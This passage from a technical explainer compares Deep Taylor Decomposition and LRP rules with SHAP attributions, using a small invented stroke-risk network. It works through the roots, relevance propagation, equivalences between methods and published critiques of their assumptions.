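The **w² rule** uses the nearest root, whatever direction it lies in. The shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector, so v = w and each input's share is proportional to its squared weight. For the invented patient, the squared weights are 1, 1 and 4. The root is (11/6, 5/6, 4/3), and the scores are 1/6 for age, 1/6 for severity and 2/3 for treatment.

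**The z+ rule** is for inputs that cannot be negative. It keeps inputs with negative weights fixed and shrinks the others towards zero by the same proportion, so the path never leaves the permitted range. Each input's share is proportional to xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺, where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, so an input with a negative weight always gets zero from that neuron. The patient's treatment value stays at 1, while age and severity shrink by a third. The root is (4/3, 2/3, 1), and the scores are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

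**The zB rule** is for inputs with a lower bound l and an upper bound h. It moves each input with a positive weight towards its lower bound and each input with a negative weight towards its upper bound. The shares are proportional to

xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

where w⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise. With bounds of 0 and 2 for all three features, the amounts for the patient are 2, 1 and 2. The root is (8/5, 4/5, 6/5), and the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

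| Rule | Inputs for which it is consistent | Age | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | any real numbers | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| z+ | zero or positive | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| zB, bounds 0 and 2 | between bounds with l ≤ 0 ≤ h | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The network, the patient and the total are the same in every row, but treatment has the largest score under the w² rule, ties for the largest under zB and has a score of zero under z+.

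Montavon and colleagues proved that each rule is consistent for the inputs in the table. The proofs cover networks with one layer of ReLU neurons whose activations are summed to give the output, and require every bias to be zero or negative. The bias condition guarantees that the path contains a root. Under the z+ rule, for instance, the path ends where all inputs with positive weights are zero. No input adds a positive amount to the weighted sum there, so the sum can be positive only if the bias is positive.

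Positive scores from these rules can be misread. The w² rule gives treatment a score of +2/3 because the root has more treatment (4/3) than the patient (1), and extra treatment would lower the output. A doctor could easily misread this score to mean that treatment raised the predicted risk. The root is also not a possible patient, since the treatment column can contain only 0 or 1.

Realistic bounds change the scores again. If scaled age and severity can range from −3 to 3 and treatment from 0 to 1, the zB scores are 5/9 for age, 4/9 for severity and 0 for treatment, because this patient is already at treatment's upper bound. The same patient without treatment has an output of 3, and the scores become 15/11, 12/11 and 6/11, so treatment contributes only when the patient is untreated. This is easier to interpret than the w² result, but it depends on the bounds that the analyst enters. An age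 range of −2 to 4, for example, would give age a smaller share.

The columns of a typical patient table often need different rules. Standardized measurements can be negative, which rules out z+ at the input layer. The w² rule doesn't limit how far it moves an input, so it gives yes/no columns impossible values. The z+ formula still returns scores when an input is negative, but the proof no longer applies. For example, an untreated patient with a scaled age of −1 and a severity of 3 has an output of 2, and z+ gives scores of −1 for age, 3 for severity and 0 for treatment. The scores sum to the output, but the score for age is negative.

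Many trained networks also have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that receives a share of the relevance. With a bias of 1, the invented patient's output would be 2, and z+ would give 1 to age, 1/2 to severity, 0 to treatment and 1/2 to the bias. The feature scores would then add up to 1.5, which is less than the output. In the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) recommend keeping all biases at or below zero during training. Anyone who follows this advice has to plan for the explanation before fitting the model, even though DTD is a post-hoc method.

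### Passing relevance through a second layer

To see relevance move through two layers, let h₁ be the output of the invented network and add a second hidden neuron, h₂ = max(0, x₃). The new output is

output = max(0, h₁ − 0.5h₂)

For the patient (2, 1, 1), both hidden neurons equal 1, and the output is 0.5. Treatment now lowers the output both directly, through its weight of −2 in h₁, and through h₂.

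The output neuron starts with a relevance of 0.5. Under the z+ rule, h₁ receives all of it, because h₂ has a negative weight. h₁ passes its 0.5 to the inputs in the same proportions as before, so age gets 1/3, severity gets 1/6 and treatment gets 0. Neither effect of treatment appears in these scores. With the w² rule for the inputs and the z+ rule for the layer above, the scores for age, severity and treatment are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3.

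If h₂ instead had a weight of +0.5, the output would be 1.5. The z+ rule would pass 1 to h₁ and 0.5 to h₂, and h₂ would pass its 0.5 on to treatment, its only input. Treatment would get nothing through h₁, so the scores would be 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Treatment's score of 1/2 would be positive even though raising treatment slightly would lower the output. The effect per unit would be −2 through h₁ and +0.5 through h₂.

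The z+ rule can give a score to a feature that the network ignores. Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules can do this. Take a network with two non-negative inputs and two hidden neurons, which compute x₁ + x₂ and x₂. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so it always equals x₁. For the inputs (2, 1), the hidden neurons are 3 and 1, and the output is 2. The z+ rule assigns all the relevance to the first hidden neuron, then divides it in proportion to that neuron's inputs, giving 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. The second neuron cancels the effect of x₂ on the output, but z+ discards negative weights, so the scores don't reflect this cancellation.

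In return, DTD's scores are more stable than those of gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare explanations of a network that outputs the larger of two non-negative inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden neurons equal max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and its output is half their sum. Gradient × input gives the whole score to whichever input is larger. It gives (1.01, 0) for the inputs (1.01, 1) but (0, 1.01) for (1, 1.01), so nearly identical inputs get opposite explanations. DTD gives about (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51). For the inputs (2, 1), DTD gives (1.5, 0.5), which are also the exact SHAP scores with a reference of zero.

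### The assumption behind deep networks

The proofs for the three rules apply to one layer of ReLU neurons. In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on both its own activation and the layers above it. DTD needs a formula for this dependence, which Montavon and colleagues call a relevance model, before it can compute a Taylor expansion of the neuron's relevance.

Their first version was itself a small neural network, which they trained to predict relevance from the activations below and the relevance above. Training one for each neuron of a large network would be impractical, so they also proposed a training-free relevance model. If the layer above uses the z+ rule, a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation aⱼ times a factor cⱼ:

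Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, with cⱼ = Σₖ [ wⱼₖ⁺Rₖ / Σₘ aₘwₘₖ⁺ ]

Here k runs over the neurons above and m over the neurons in the same layer as j. The training-free model assumes that cⱼ stays constant while DTD expands the neuron. The relevance is then the original ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by cⱼ, which is positive. This factor cancels out when DTD computes the shares, so the one-layer rules apply unchanged. The argument requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where the analyst can choose the w² or zB rule to suit the data.

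The factor c changes with the input, although the method treats it as constant. In the two-layer example, c for h₁ is the output divided by h₁, so c is 0.5 for the patient. If the patient's scaled age rises from 2 to 3, h₁ becomes 2, the output becomes 1.5, and c rises to 0.75.

This network is small enough to check how much the assumption matters. As long as x₃ is not negative, the relevance of h₁ is exactly max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2.5x₃), because h₁ receives the entire output. Applying the w² rule to this exact function gives scores of about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.38, compared with 0.08, 0.08 and 0.33 under the training-free model. The error is small and does not change the ranking. For the z+ rule, both calculations give 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

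In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that cⱼ depends on the neuron's activation only indirectly, through two nested sums that dilute its effect. Sums with more terms dilute it more, so the defence is weaker for a narrow network. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) replies that no single constant can hold for all inputs, and that the approximation could be right only if the root lies in the same linear piece of the network as the input. The paper also shows that the rules do not ensure this.

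The tutorial's advice is also hard to apply to clinical tables. It recommends using few fully connected layers (layers in which every neuron receives every activation from the layer below), because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in them. Image networks can do this with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives activations from only a small patch of the layer below, but a standard feedforward network for patient records consists entirely of fully connected layers.

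In 2015, Montavon and colleagues tested DTD on images of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of the digits was a target from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit was always a distractor from 4 to 9. They compared DTD with a nearest-root expansion of the whole network and with squared slopes. DTD's scores were never negative and added up to the output, as the theory predicts, while the scores from the whole-network expansion failed to account for a large part of the output. The zB scores covered the target digit well, but the w² scores were blurred and lined up with it less closely.

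A second experiment used a network with two layers of ReLU neurons. The training-free model gave heatmaps about as good as the trained relevance model's, and its scores still added up exactly. These tests confirm that the calculation has the properties built into it and can locate a digit, but they don't test whether it divides credit correctly among the columns of a patient table, where nobody can check the answer by eye.

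### DTD and the other LRP rules

One of the original LRP rules, the αβ rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢⱼ = [ α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻ ] × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here zᵢⱼ is the input times its weight, and the superscripts mark its positive and negative parts. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term disappears, and for non-negative inputs the formula reduces to the z+ rule. DTD therefore derived one setting of a formula that Bach and colleagues had already proposed.

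Setting α = 2 and β = 1 allows negative scores. For the invented patient, the positive part gives 4/3 to age and 2/3 to severity, and the negative part gives −1 to treatment. Montavon and colleagues recommend this setting in their tutorial when an explanation needs negative relevance. In the 2015 experiments, they found no setting of LRP that worked best everywhere. They reported that this one did well on one large image network, left too few pixels with relevance on another, and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. DTD's results varied less between networks, but LRP's heatmaps were sharper, with very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image.

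Three more rules are now common, and Samek and colleagues show that DTD can derive all of them with suitable roots.

**LRP-0**, also called the z rule, distributes relevance among the inputs in proportion to each input times its weight, including negative products. Its search direction is v = x, which leads towards the origin. In a ReLU network without biases, using LRP-0 in every layer gives exactly gradient × input. For the invented patient, the scores are 2, 1 and −2. In the two-layer example, they are 2, 1 and −2.5, so both effects of treatment appear.

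**The ε rule** adds a small number, ε, to the denominator of LRP-0, with the same sign as the denominator. This keeps the shares from becoming enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, but it also absorbs some relevance, so the scores no longer add up exactly. With an unusually large ε of 0.25, the invented patient's scores are 1.6, 0.8 and −1.6, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

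**The γ rule** keeps negative contributions but emphasizes positive ones. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, so positive weights grow by a factor of 1 + γ and negative weights stay the same. In the invented patient example, setting γ = 1 changes the weights to 2, 2 and −2, and the scores are 1, 1/2 and −1/2. Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0, and as γ grows, the scores approach those of the z+ rule.

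| Rule | Age | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| ε = 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 1 |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| z+ (α = 1, β = 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone reading an LRP or DTD result therefore needs to know the rule and its settings for each layer. Analysts often use different rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues consider the γ rule suitable for the lower convolutional layers of an image network, and LRP-0 or the ε rule suitable for other layers. Sarpong and Commey report that in experiments, such combinations have matched the behavior of models better than any single rule.

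All these rules are quick to compute. Samek and colleagues explained about 204 predictions per second with LRP on a standard image network, compared with 6 for a method that averages slopes along a path and 2 for one that covers parts of the image in turn. An LRP explanation took about three times as long as a prediction. The rules use no random sampling, so repeating the calculation on the same network and patient gives the same scores.

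Researchers continue to use DTD to derive rules for new kinds of network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes it as the principle behind LRP rules for the softmax layers of transformers, the networks used in language models. In *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023), Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues applied DTD to networks trained to reproduce their own input, where a large error signals an unusual record. A perfect reproduction is the natural root, but the slope of the squared error is zero there, so a first-order expansion gives every feature a score of zero. They used the second-order terms instead. Each of these involves only one feature, so none had to be split between features. They tried the resulting rule on images and on database logs with 21 features.

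The derivations do not determine which rule to use. Sixt and Landgraf point out that a feature's permitted range narrows the choice of root but still leaves many options, and that DTD has no equivalent of Shapley's axioms, which determine a single answer once the value function is fixed. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the rule for each layer a design choice that researchers should justify. For a table of patient data, that justification has to cover how the inputs were scaled, whether the biases are positive and whether the explanation must be able to show that a feature lowers the risk.

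## Where the mathematics makes the two agree and where it makes them part

The invented network computes output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃), where x₁ is scaled age, x₂ is scaled stroke severity and x₃ is treatment. The patient's inputs are (2, 1, 1), which give an output of 1. The table compares the main scores from the last two sections.

| Method | Age | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
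| SHAP, reference (0, 0, 0) | 4/3 | 5/6 | −7/6 | 1 |
| SHAP, reference (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| SHAP, both references as background | 7/6 | 5/12 | −19/12 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 1 |
| DTD, z+ rule | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| DTD, w² rule | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

SHAP gives treatment a negative score, the z+ rule gives it zero, and the w² rule gives it the largest positive score. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods use different references or different definitions of absence, their disagreement reflects those choices and reveals little about the model. Such choices explain part of the disagreement in the table, but the methods also differ in how they treat evidence that lowers the output and how they divide effects that need several features at once. DTD's scores also depend on the network's internal structure as well as its output.

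### The reference behind a DTD score

DTD uses no background sample, but every rule compares the patient with a root point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* therefore calls LRP an "implicit-baseline" method. In a network with a single neuron, the root point accounts for the entire difference between SHAP and the DTD rules in the table. The z+ root for the patient is (4/3, 2/3, 1). If SHAP uses that point as its reference, it gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which are the z+ scores. If SHAP uses the w² root, (11/6, 5/6, 4/3), it gives the w² scores.

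The scores match because, under both rules, moving an input from its root value to the patient's value never lowers the weighted sum. The sum is zero at the root, so it can't be negative for any mixture of root and patient values, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The neuron is therefore linear across all these mixtures, which makes each SHAP score a weight times the input's difference from the reference. DTD computes its scores the same way.

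This also explains why z+ gives treatment a score of zero. Its root is another treated patient, and treatment cannot account for a difference between two people who both received it. SHAP gave severity a score of zero for the same reason when the patient and the reference had equally severe strokes.

An analyst who uses SHAP chooses the reference, can report it and can keep it the same for everyone. A DTD rule produces a new root for each patient, which the analyst never has to look at. For the same patient without treatment, the z+ root is (0, 0, 0). The rule therefore compares the treated patient with someone whose scaled age is 4/3 and the untreated patient with someone of average age, so their age scores are relative to different ages.

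In a deeper network, the roots may not all describe the same person. The two-layer example in the previous section had the output max(0, h₁ − 0.5h₂), with both hidden neurons equal to 1 for the patient. The z+ rule expands the output neuron around a point where h₁ is 0.5, then expands h₁ around a point where h₁ is 0, and no patient has both values. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) describes relevance propagation as showing how the output is shared among the inputs, not how it would respond if they changed. SHAP scores are averages of responses to such changes.

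The reference also affects the total that SHAP divides up. Rescaling one set of scores to match the other's total usually helps, but it is impossible when the SHAP total is zero, as with the two-record background in the table.

### Linear models

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, possibly plus a constant. Each SHAP score against a single reference is then a weight times a difference from the reference, so averaging over the background sample gives

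φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

This is the marginal version of SHAP, and the formula holds even if the features are correlated. Gradient × input and LRP-0 both give wᵢxᵢ.

The z+ rule keeps only the positive products and rescales them. Let P be the sum of the positive products and N the combined size of the negative ones. If no input is negative, there is no constant and P is larger than N, an input with a positive product gets

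wᵢxᵢ × (P − N)/P

and every other input gets zero. For the invented patient, P is 3 and N is 2, so z+ multiplies the positive products by 1/3.

Without the ReLU, the invented network computes the linear score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. Suppose age and severity each have a mean of zero in the background sample. The mean of the treatment column is the proportion of patients treated.

| Method | Age | Severity | Treatment |
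|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 80 percent of background treated | 2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| SHAP, 10 percent of background treated | 2 | 1 | −1.8 |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| z+ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

SHAP and gradient × input coincide when every column has a mean of zero in the background data. Standardized measurements meet this condition if the background is the sample used to standardize them. Columns of zeros and ones meet it only if every background value is zero. If the weight for treatment is the same in two hospitals, a treated patient gets a small SHAP score for treatment in the hospital where most patients receive the drug and a large one in the hospital where few do.

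The z+ rule multiplies all positive products by the same factor, so it never changes their order. It ranks all the inputs by absolute size in the same order as gradient × input if every product is positive, or if only one is negative and it is smaller in size than the rest. Two or more negative products would tie because z+ sets them to zero. Under the same conditions, z+ agrees with SHAP when the column means are zero. With other means, agreement depends on the background. In the table, z+ and SHAP give the same ranking when 80 percent of the background is treated, but SHAP ranks treatment above severity when only 10 percent is.

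The methods also differ when an input is zero. For an untreated patient, SHAP with the 80 percent background gives treatment a score of −2 × (0 − 0.8) = +1.6, meaning that the lack of treatment raised the predicted risk. At the input layer, LRP-0 and z+ always give a zero input a score of zero, because they multiply the weight by the input. Many columns in clinical tables use zero to mean "no", and the absence of a symptom can be good evidence about a patient. The w² and zB rules can give these entries a nonzero score, because their roots may have a value other than zero in that column.

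### Equivalences and their conditions

Samek and colleagues collected several cases in which methods from different families give identical scores. The widest agreement is for linear models without a constant, where SHAP with a reference of zero, LRP-0 and a Taylor expansion around zero all give wᵢxᵢ. Occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records how much the output falls, also gives this score.

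Occlusion also equals the Shapley value in an additive model, where each feature has its own curve and the output is the sum of the curves. Removing a feature then has the same effect whichever other features are present. Gradient × input no longer matches them, because it uses only the slope at the patient's values, and the slope changes along a curve. For example, in the model x₁² + x₂ with a reference of zero, a patient with x₁ = 3 gets a Shapley value of 9 for x₁, while gradient × input gives 6 × 3 = 18.

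For deep ReLU networks without biases, Samek and colleagues report two further results:

- Using LRP-0 in every layer is equivalent to a Taylor expansion at a point just beside zero, on the line to the patient. It also gives the same scores as integrated gradients, the single-reference form of expected gradients, with a reference of zero. Doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles every activation, so no neuron switches on or off along that line and the slopes stay constant.
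- The γ rule in a given layer is equivalent to one step of DTD, with the root on a particular line through the activations. This assumes, as DTD does, that the factor linking a neuron's relevance to its activation is constant.

Neither result connects LRP to the Shapley value. No method in Samek and colleagues' summary table matches the Shapley value for deep ReLU networks in general.

Biases can break these equivalences. Suppose the invented network has a bias of −1 and the patient has the values (3, 1, 1), so the output is again 1. LRP-0 assigns 3, 1 and −2 to the features and −1 to the bias. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5, 0.5 and −1 to the features, because the neuron is inactive and the slopes are zero along the first half of the line from zero to the patient's values. The DTD proofs allow negative biases, so this equivalence can fail even for a network that satisfies their conditions.

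For the original patient, expected gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP-0 all give (2, 1, −2) with a reference of zero, while the exact SHAP scores are (4/3, 5/6, −7/6). A study comparing one of the fast SHAP approximations with LRP-0 could therefore find perfect agreement that follows from algebra alone and is not independent evidence that the scores are right.

Both families include methods that work backwards through the layers, so that alone does not distinguish them. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) treats one approximation to the Shapley value as a member of a broad LRP class, with its own propagation rule. In the paper's tests on fully connected networks, other LRP rules separated the inputs' importance less clearly. Since all of these rules pass scores backwards, the difference came from the choice of rule.

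Whether the methods agree can also depend on the patient, even within one network. If the invented patient is untreated, the input values are (2, 1, 0) and the output is 3. SHAP with a reference of zero, LRP-0 and z+ then all give (2, 1, 0), because no input lowers the sum and the ReLU never cuts anything off. The w² rule still differs, giving (1/2, 1/2, 2). SHAP, LRP-0 and z+ differ from one another only when some inputs raise the sum and others lower it, which is common among real patients.

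### Evidence that lowers the output

The z+ rule gives no negative scores and shrinks the positive ones so that they still add up to the model's output. Age scores 2 for the untreated patient and 2/3 for the treated one. A doctor comparing the two patients' explanations would see that age matters less for the treated patient but would find no sign that treatment was the reason. SHAP also lowers the score for age, from 2 to 4/3, but it gives treatment a score of −7/6.

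The two methods differ more sharply when the output is zero. For a treated patient with scaled age and severity both equal to 1, DTD gives every feature a score of zero. SHAP with a reference of zero gives 1/2 to age, 1/2 to severity and −1 to treatment. Both sets of scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, but only the SHAP scores show that age and severity would have raised the output if treatment had not offset them.

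An LRP rule that permits negative scores can still give scores that differ from SHAP's. With α = 2 and β = 1, the scores for the original patient are (4/3, 2/3, −1), which look close to SHAP's, but this resemblance depends on the numbers chosen. In a single neuron with evidence in both directions, this setting always makes the negative scores add up to minus the output, however strong the negative evidence is. Raising the patient's scaled age from 2 to 3 raises the output from 1 to 2, so the treatment score changes from −1 to −2. Treatment lowers the output by 2 in both cases, from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2, and SHAP gives it −7/6 both times.

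### Dividing joint effects

The ReLU makes the effect of treatment depend on age and severity, so part of the output comes from combinations of features. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sorts fourteen methods partly by whether they account for these interaction effects and whether they separate positive from negative contributions. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) works out how each method divides the interaction effects among the features.

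The analysis splits the output into the reference output, an independent effect for each feature and an interaction effect for each group of features. A group's interaction effect is the output when only that group is present, minus the reference output and the effects of all single features and smaller groups within it. For the original patient and a reference of zero, the effects are 2 for age, 1 for severity, −2 for age with treatment, −1 for severity with treatment and 1 for all three together, the same amounts used earlier to check the SHAP scores. Treatment alone and the pair of age and severity both have effects of zero. Deng and colleagues prove that the Shapley value gives each feature its whole independent effect and an equal share of every interaction effect involving it, which here gives (4/3, 5/6, −7/6) again.

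Deng and colleagues analyse DTD's z+ rule, calling an input positive if its value times its weight is above zero and negative otherwise. The rule gives negative inputs no attribution. It assigns any interaction between positive and negative inputs entirely to the positive ones. Even effects that arise only among negative inputs go to the positive ones, in proportion to the positive inputs' weighted values.

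The proof expands the neuron's activation function as a Taylor series, so the function must be smooth. A neuron that squares its weighted sum shows the result exactly, because its series has only a few terms. With the same weights and patient, the output is (2 + 1 − 2)² = 1. Multiplying out the square gives six effects.

| Features | Effect | Shapley division | z+ division |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 4 | age 4 | age 4 |
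| severity | 1 | severity 1 | severity 1 |
| treatment | 4 | treatment 4 | age 8/3, severity 4/3 |
| age and severity | 4 | 2 each | 2 each |
| age and treatment | −8 | −4 each | age −8 |
| severity and treatment | −4 | −2 each | severity −4 |

The Shapley column adds up to 2 for age, 1 for severity and −2 for treatment. The z+ column adds up to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Treatment's own effect of 4 is credited to age and severity.

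Similar shifts explain the gap between the SHAP and z+ scores in the ReLU network. SHAP assigns treatment half of its −2 interaction with age and half of its −1 interaction with severity. Assigning all of the −2 to age and all of the −1 to severity changes the scores for age, severity and treatment from (4/3, 5/6, −7/6) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). These new scores are equal shares of the joint effect of all three features. Dividing that effect between age and severity in the ratio 2 to 1 instead gives the z+ scores.

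The theorem about DTD is narrower than the one about Shapley values. It covers only one step from a layer to the layer below, not what happens to an interaction between two patient features after several steps. It also replaces the ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape. With a bias of zero, the Taylor series of softplus converges only within a limited distance, which shrinks towards zero as the curve approaches the ReLU. The Shapley result avoids this problem because the interaction effects can be calculated from the network's outputs without derivatives.

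Deng and colleagues checked seven of their fourteen formulas numerically on handwritten digits. The Shapley value formula had no error on quadratic models and an average error of 1.18 percent on a small network with smooth activations. They did not check the formulas for any of the methods that work backwards through the layers, including DTD, because those formulas mainly describe single steps.

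Deng and colleagues then judged the methods by three principles, though they add that meeting all three does not make a method ideal. A method should leave little of the output unexplained, assign each effect only to the features that produce it, and assign all of each effect. The Shapley value meets all three. DTD violates the second by assigning some effects to features that don't produce them. Gradient × input and the ε rule leave too much unexplained because they use only first-order terms.

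Whether DTD assigns effects correctly also depends on the reference. The analysis measures effects from zero, but the z+ rule uses the root (4/3, 2/3, 1). Measured from that root, the ReLU network's only effects are independent ones of 2/3 for age and 1/3 for severity, and the z+ rule assigns each to the right feature. For a single neuron, one can therefore defend the rule as correctly dividing the change in output from its own root instead of from zero. That defence fails for networks in which no reference would produce the z+ scores.

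### One function, several networks

Sarpong and Commey define implementation invariance as the requirement that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Exact SHAP scores satisfy it because they depend only on the network's outputs. The DTD rules also use the weights and activations inside the network, so they can violate it.

Two different networks can both return x₁ for all non-negative inputs x₁ and x₂. The first is a single neuron, max(0, x₁). The second has two hidden neurons, u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₂), and its output is max(0, u₁ − u₂), which equals x₁ because u₁ − u₂ = x₁. For the inputs (1, 1) and a reference of zero, SHAP gives (1, 0) for both networks. The z+ rule also gives (1, 0) for the single neuron. In the larger network, it assigns all the relevance to u₁ and then divides it equally between the two inputs, so the scores are (1/2,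 1/2).

The previous section used a network of this kind to show that z+ can credit an input that has no effect on the output. SHAP gives x₂ no credit here, whatever the reference, because changing x₂ never changes the output. The amount that z+ wrongly credits to x₂ can be arbitrarily close to the whole output. For example, if u₁ is max(0, x₁ + 9x₂) and u₂ is max(0, 9x₂), the network still returns x₁, but z+ gives 0.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂.

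The restriction to non-negative inputs is only for simplicity. Adding the hidden neurons max(0, −x₁ − x₂) and max(0, −x₂) to the original pair, with output weights of −1 and +1 respectively, makes the network equal max(0, x₁) for all real inputs. Both new neurons are zero at (1, 1), so the z+ scores at that point are still (1/2, 1/2).

Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation-invariant for its standard rules on certain types of network. They count the γ rule among the most common rules, but with γ = 1 it gives (2/3, 1/3) for the network with u₁ and u₂ and (1, 0) for the single neuron. LRP-0 gives the same result for both because, without biases, it equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes.

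Ordinary ways of computing the same quantity, not just cancelling neurons, can produce different scores. In the last section, DTD and SHAP gave the same scores at (2, 1) for a network that outputs the larger of two non-negative inputs. Two smaller networks compute the same function.

| Hidden neurons | Output | z+ scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), x₁ + x₂ | half their sum | (1.5, 0.5) |
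| max(0, x₁ − x₂), x₂ | their sum | (1, 1) |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁), x₁ | their sum | (2, 0) |

With a reference of zero, SHAP gives (1.5, 0.5) for all three. The earlier agreement was thus a product of the wiring.

Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer might accept this dependence. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends LRP for that purpose, to audit which variables a network relies on and whether they make physical sense. But the z+ rule doesn't reliably show the internal calculation either. In the network with u₁ and u₂, the most important step for x₂ is the subtraction that removes it, and the rule discards that step because its weight is negative.

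Training compares a network's outputs with the known outcomes, so it doesn't directly select for one wiring over another. Two networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights could predict the same risk for every patient and still give different DTD scores. Their SHAP values could differ too, even though SHAP depends only on a network's outputs, because SHAP evaluates the networks on mixtures of patient and background values, where their predictions may disagree.

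## What has been proved against each method, and the replies

Critics of DTD have proved results about whether its root points meet the conditions of Taylor's theorem and whether its scores reflect the whole network. Critics of SHAP have proved results about what its averages mean and about the artificial records it feeds to the model. A further theorem shows a weakness in SHAP and many other attribution methods. The theorem does not formally apply to DTD, but DTD's scores have much the same weakness.

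### Root points in the wrong place

A ReLU network divides the space of possible patients into regions where its output is linear. The slopes of the output are constant within a region but can change abruptly at its border. A first-order Taylor expansion is therefore exact if the root point lies in the patient's own region. If the root lies elsewhere, the slopes there may be quite different, so nothing limits the error.

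Sixt and Landgraf prove that this condition applies just as strictly when DTD works layer by layer. At each layer, a valid root must lie where the rest of the network, from that layer up to the output, has the same slopes as it has for the patient. DTD's roots must therefore still lie in the same small regions, although the method was supposed to avoid the difficulties of finding a root for the whole network.

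The two-layer network from the section on DTD shows how a rule can break the condition. Its output is max(0, h₁ − 0.5h₂), where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃) and h₂ = max(0, x₃). For the patient (2, 1, 1), the z+ rule expands h₁ around the root (4/3, 2/3, 1), where h₁ is zero. But the output neuron switches off when h₁ falls below 0.5, so this root lies outside the patient's region. The nearest valid point along the same path is (5/3, 5/6, 1). In this case the mistake doesn't change the scores, which are 1/3, 1/6 and 0 from either point.

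Sixt and Landgraf tested how often the rules choose invalid roots, using a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons. They gave it random weights and kept the biases at or below zero, as Montavon and colleagues had recommended. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and compared the slopes at each input with those at its root points. With the γ rule at γ = 1, the slopes matched for only 38.70 percent of the roots, whereas the theory requires 100 percent. In 13.85 percent of cases, the network's output at the root equaled its output at the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule also fell short of 100 percent.

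Two points in the same region must have equal slopes, but equal slopes do not prove that they share a region, so the true share of valid roots could be even lower. Sixt and Landgraf did not train the network, so the percentages are not estimates for a trained clinical model. They wanted a counterexample to a general guarantee, and one network is enough for that. The percentages do concern DTD as people use it, because the scores matched those of a standard software package to within 10⁻⁸.

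Keeping the biases at or below zero does not solve the problem. If every bias is −1, the output is zero when all inputs are zero, but the slopes at that point are also zero, so a Taylor expansion there gives no explanation. Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer would then add a higher order of derivative, and nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

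### One root point, three explanations

Sixt and Landgraf also considered small changes to the input. If the root points stay fixed under these changes, DTD's scores reduce to the gradient of the output times the difference between the input and its root. If the root is zero, this product is gradient × input, the method whose instability DTD was meant to avoid.

Under the usual rules, the roots move with the input. How they move affects the scores in the layers below, but the theory hardly restricts this movement. One example is the network from the previous section that always returns x₁. For non-negative inputs, its hidden neurons are u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = x₂, and its output is u₁ − u₂. For the inputs (1, 1), the hidden values are (2, 1), and the z+ root for the output neuron is (1, 1). All the relevance goes to u₁, which then passes it on to x₁ and x₂.

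| How the root (1, 1) moves when the input changes | Relevance of u₁ as a function of the inputs | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| both coordinates equal u₂ | u₁ − u₂ = x₁ | 1, 0 |
| both coordinates equal u₁ − u₂ | u₂ = x₂ | 0, 1 |
| training-free model, u₁ times a constant | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

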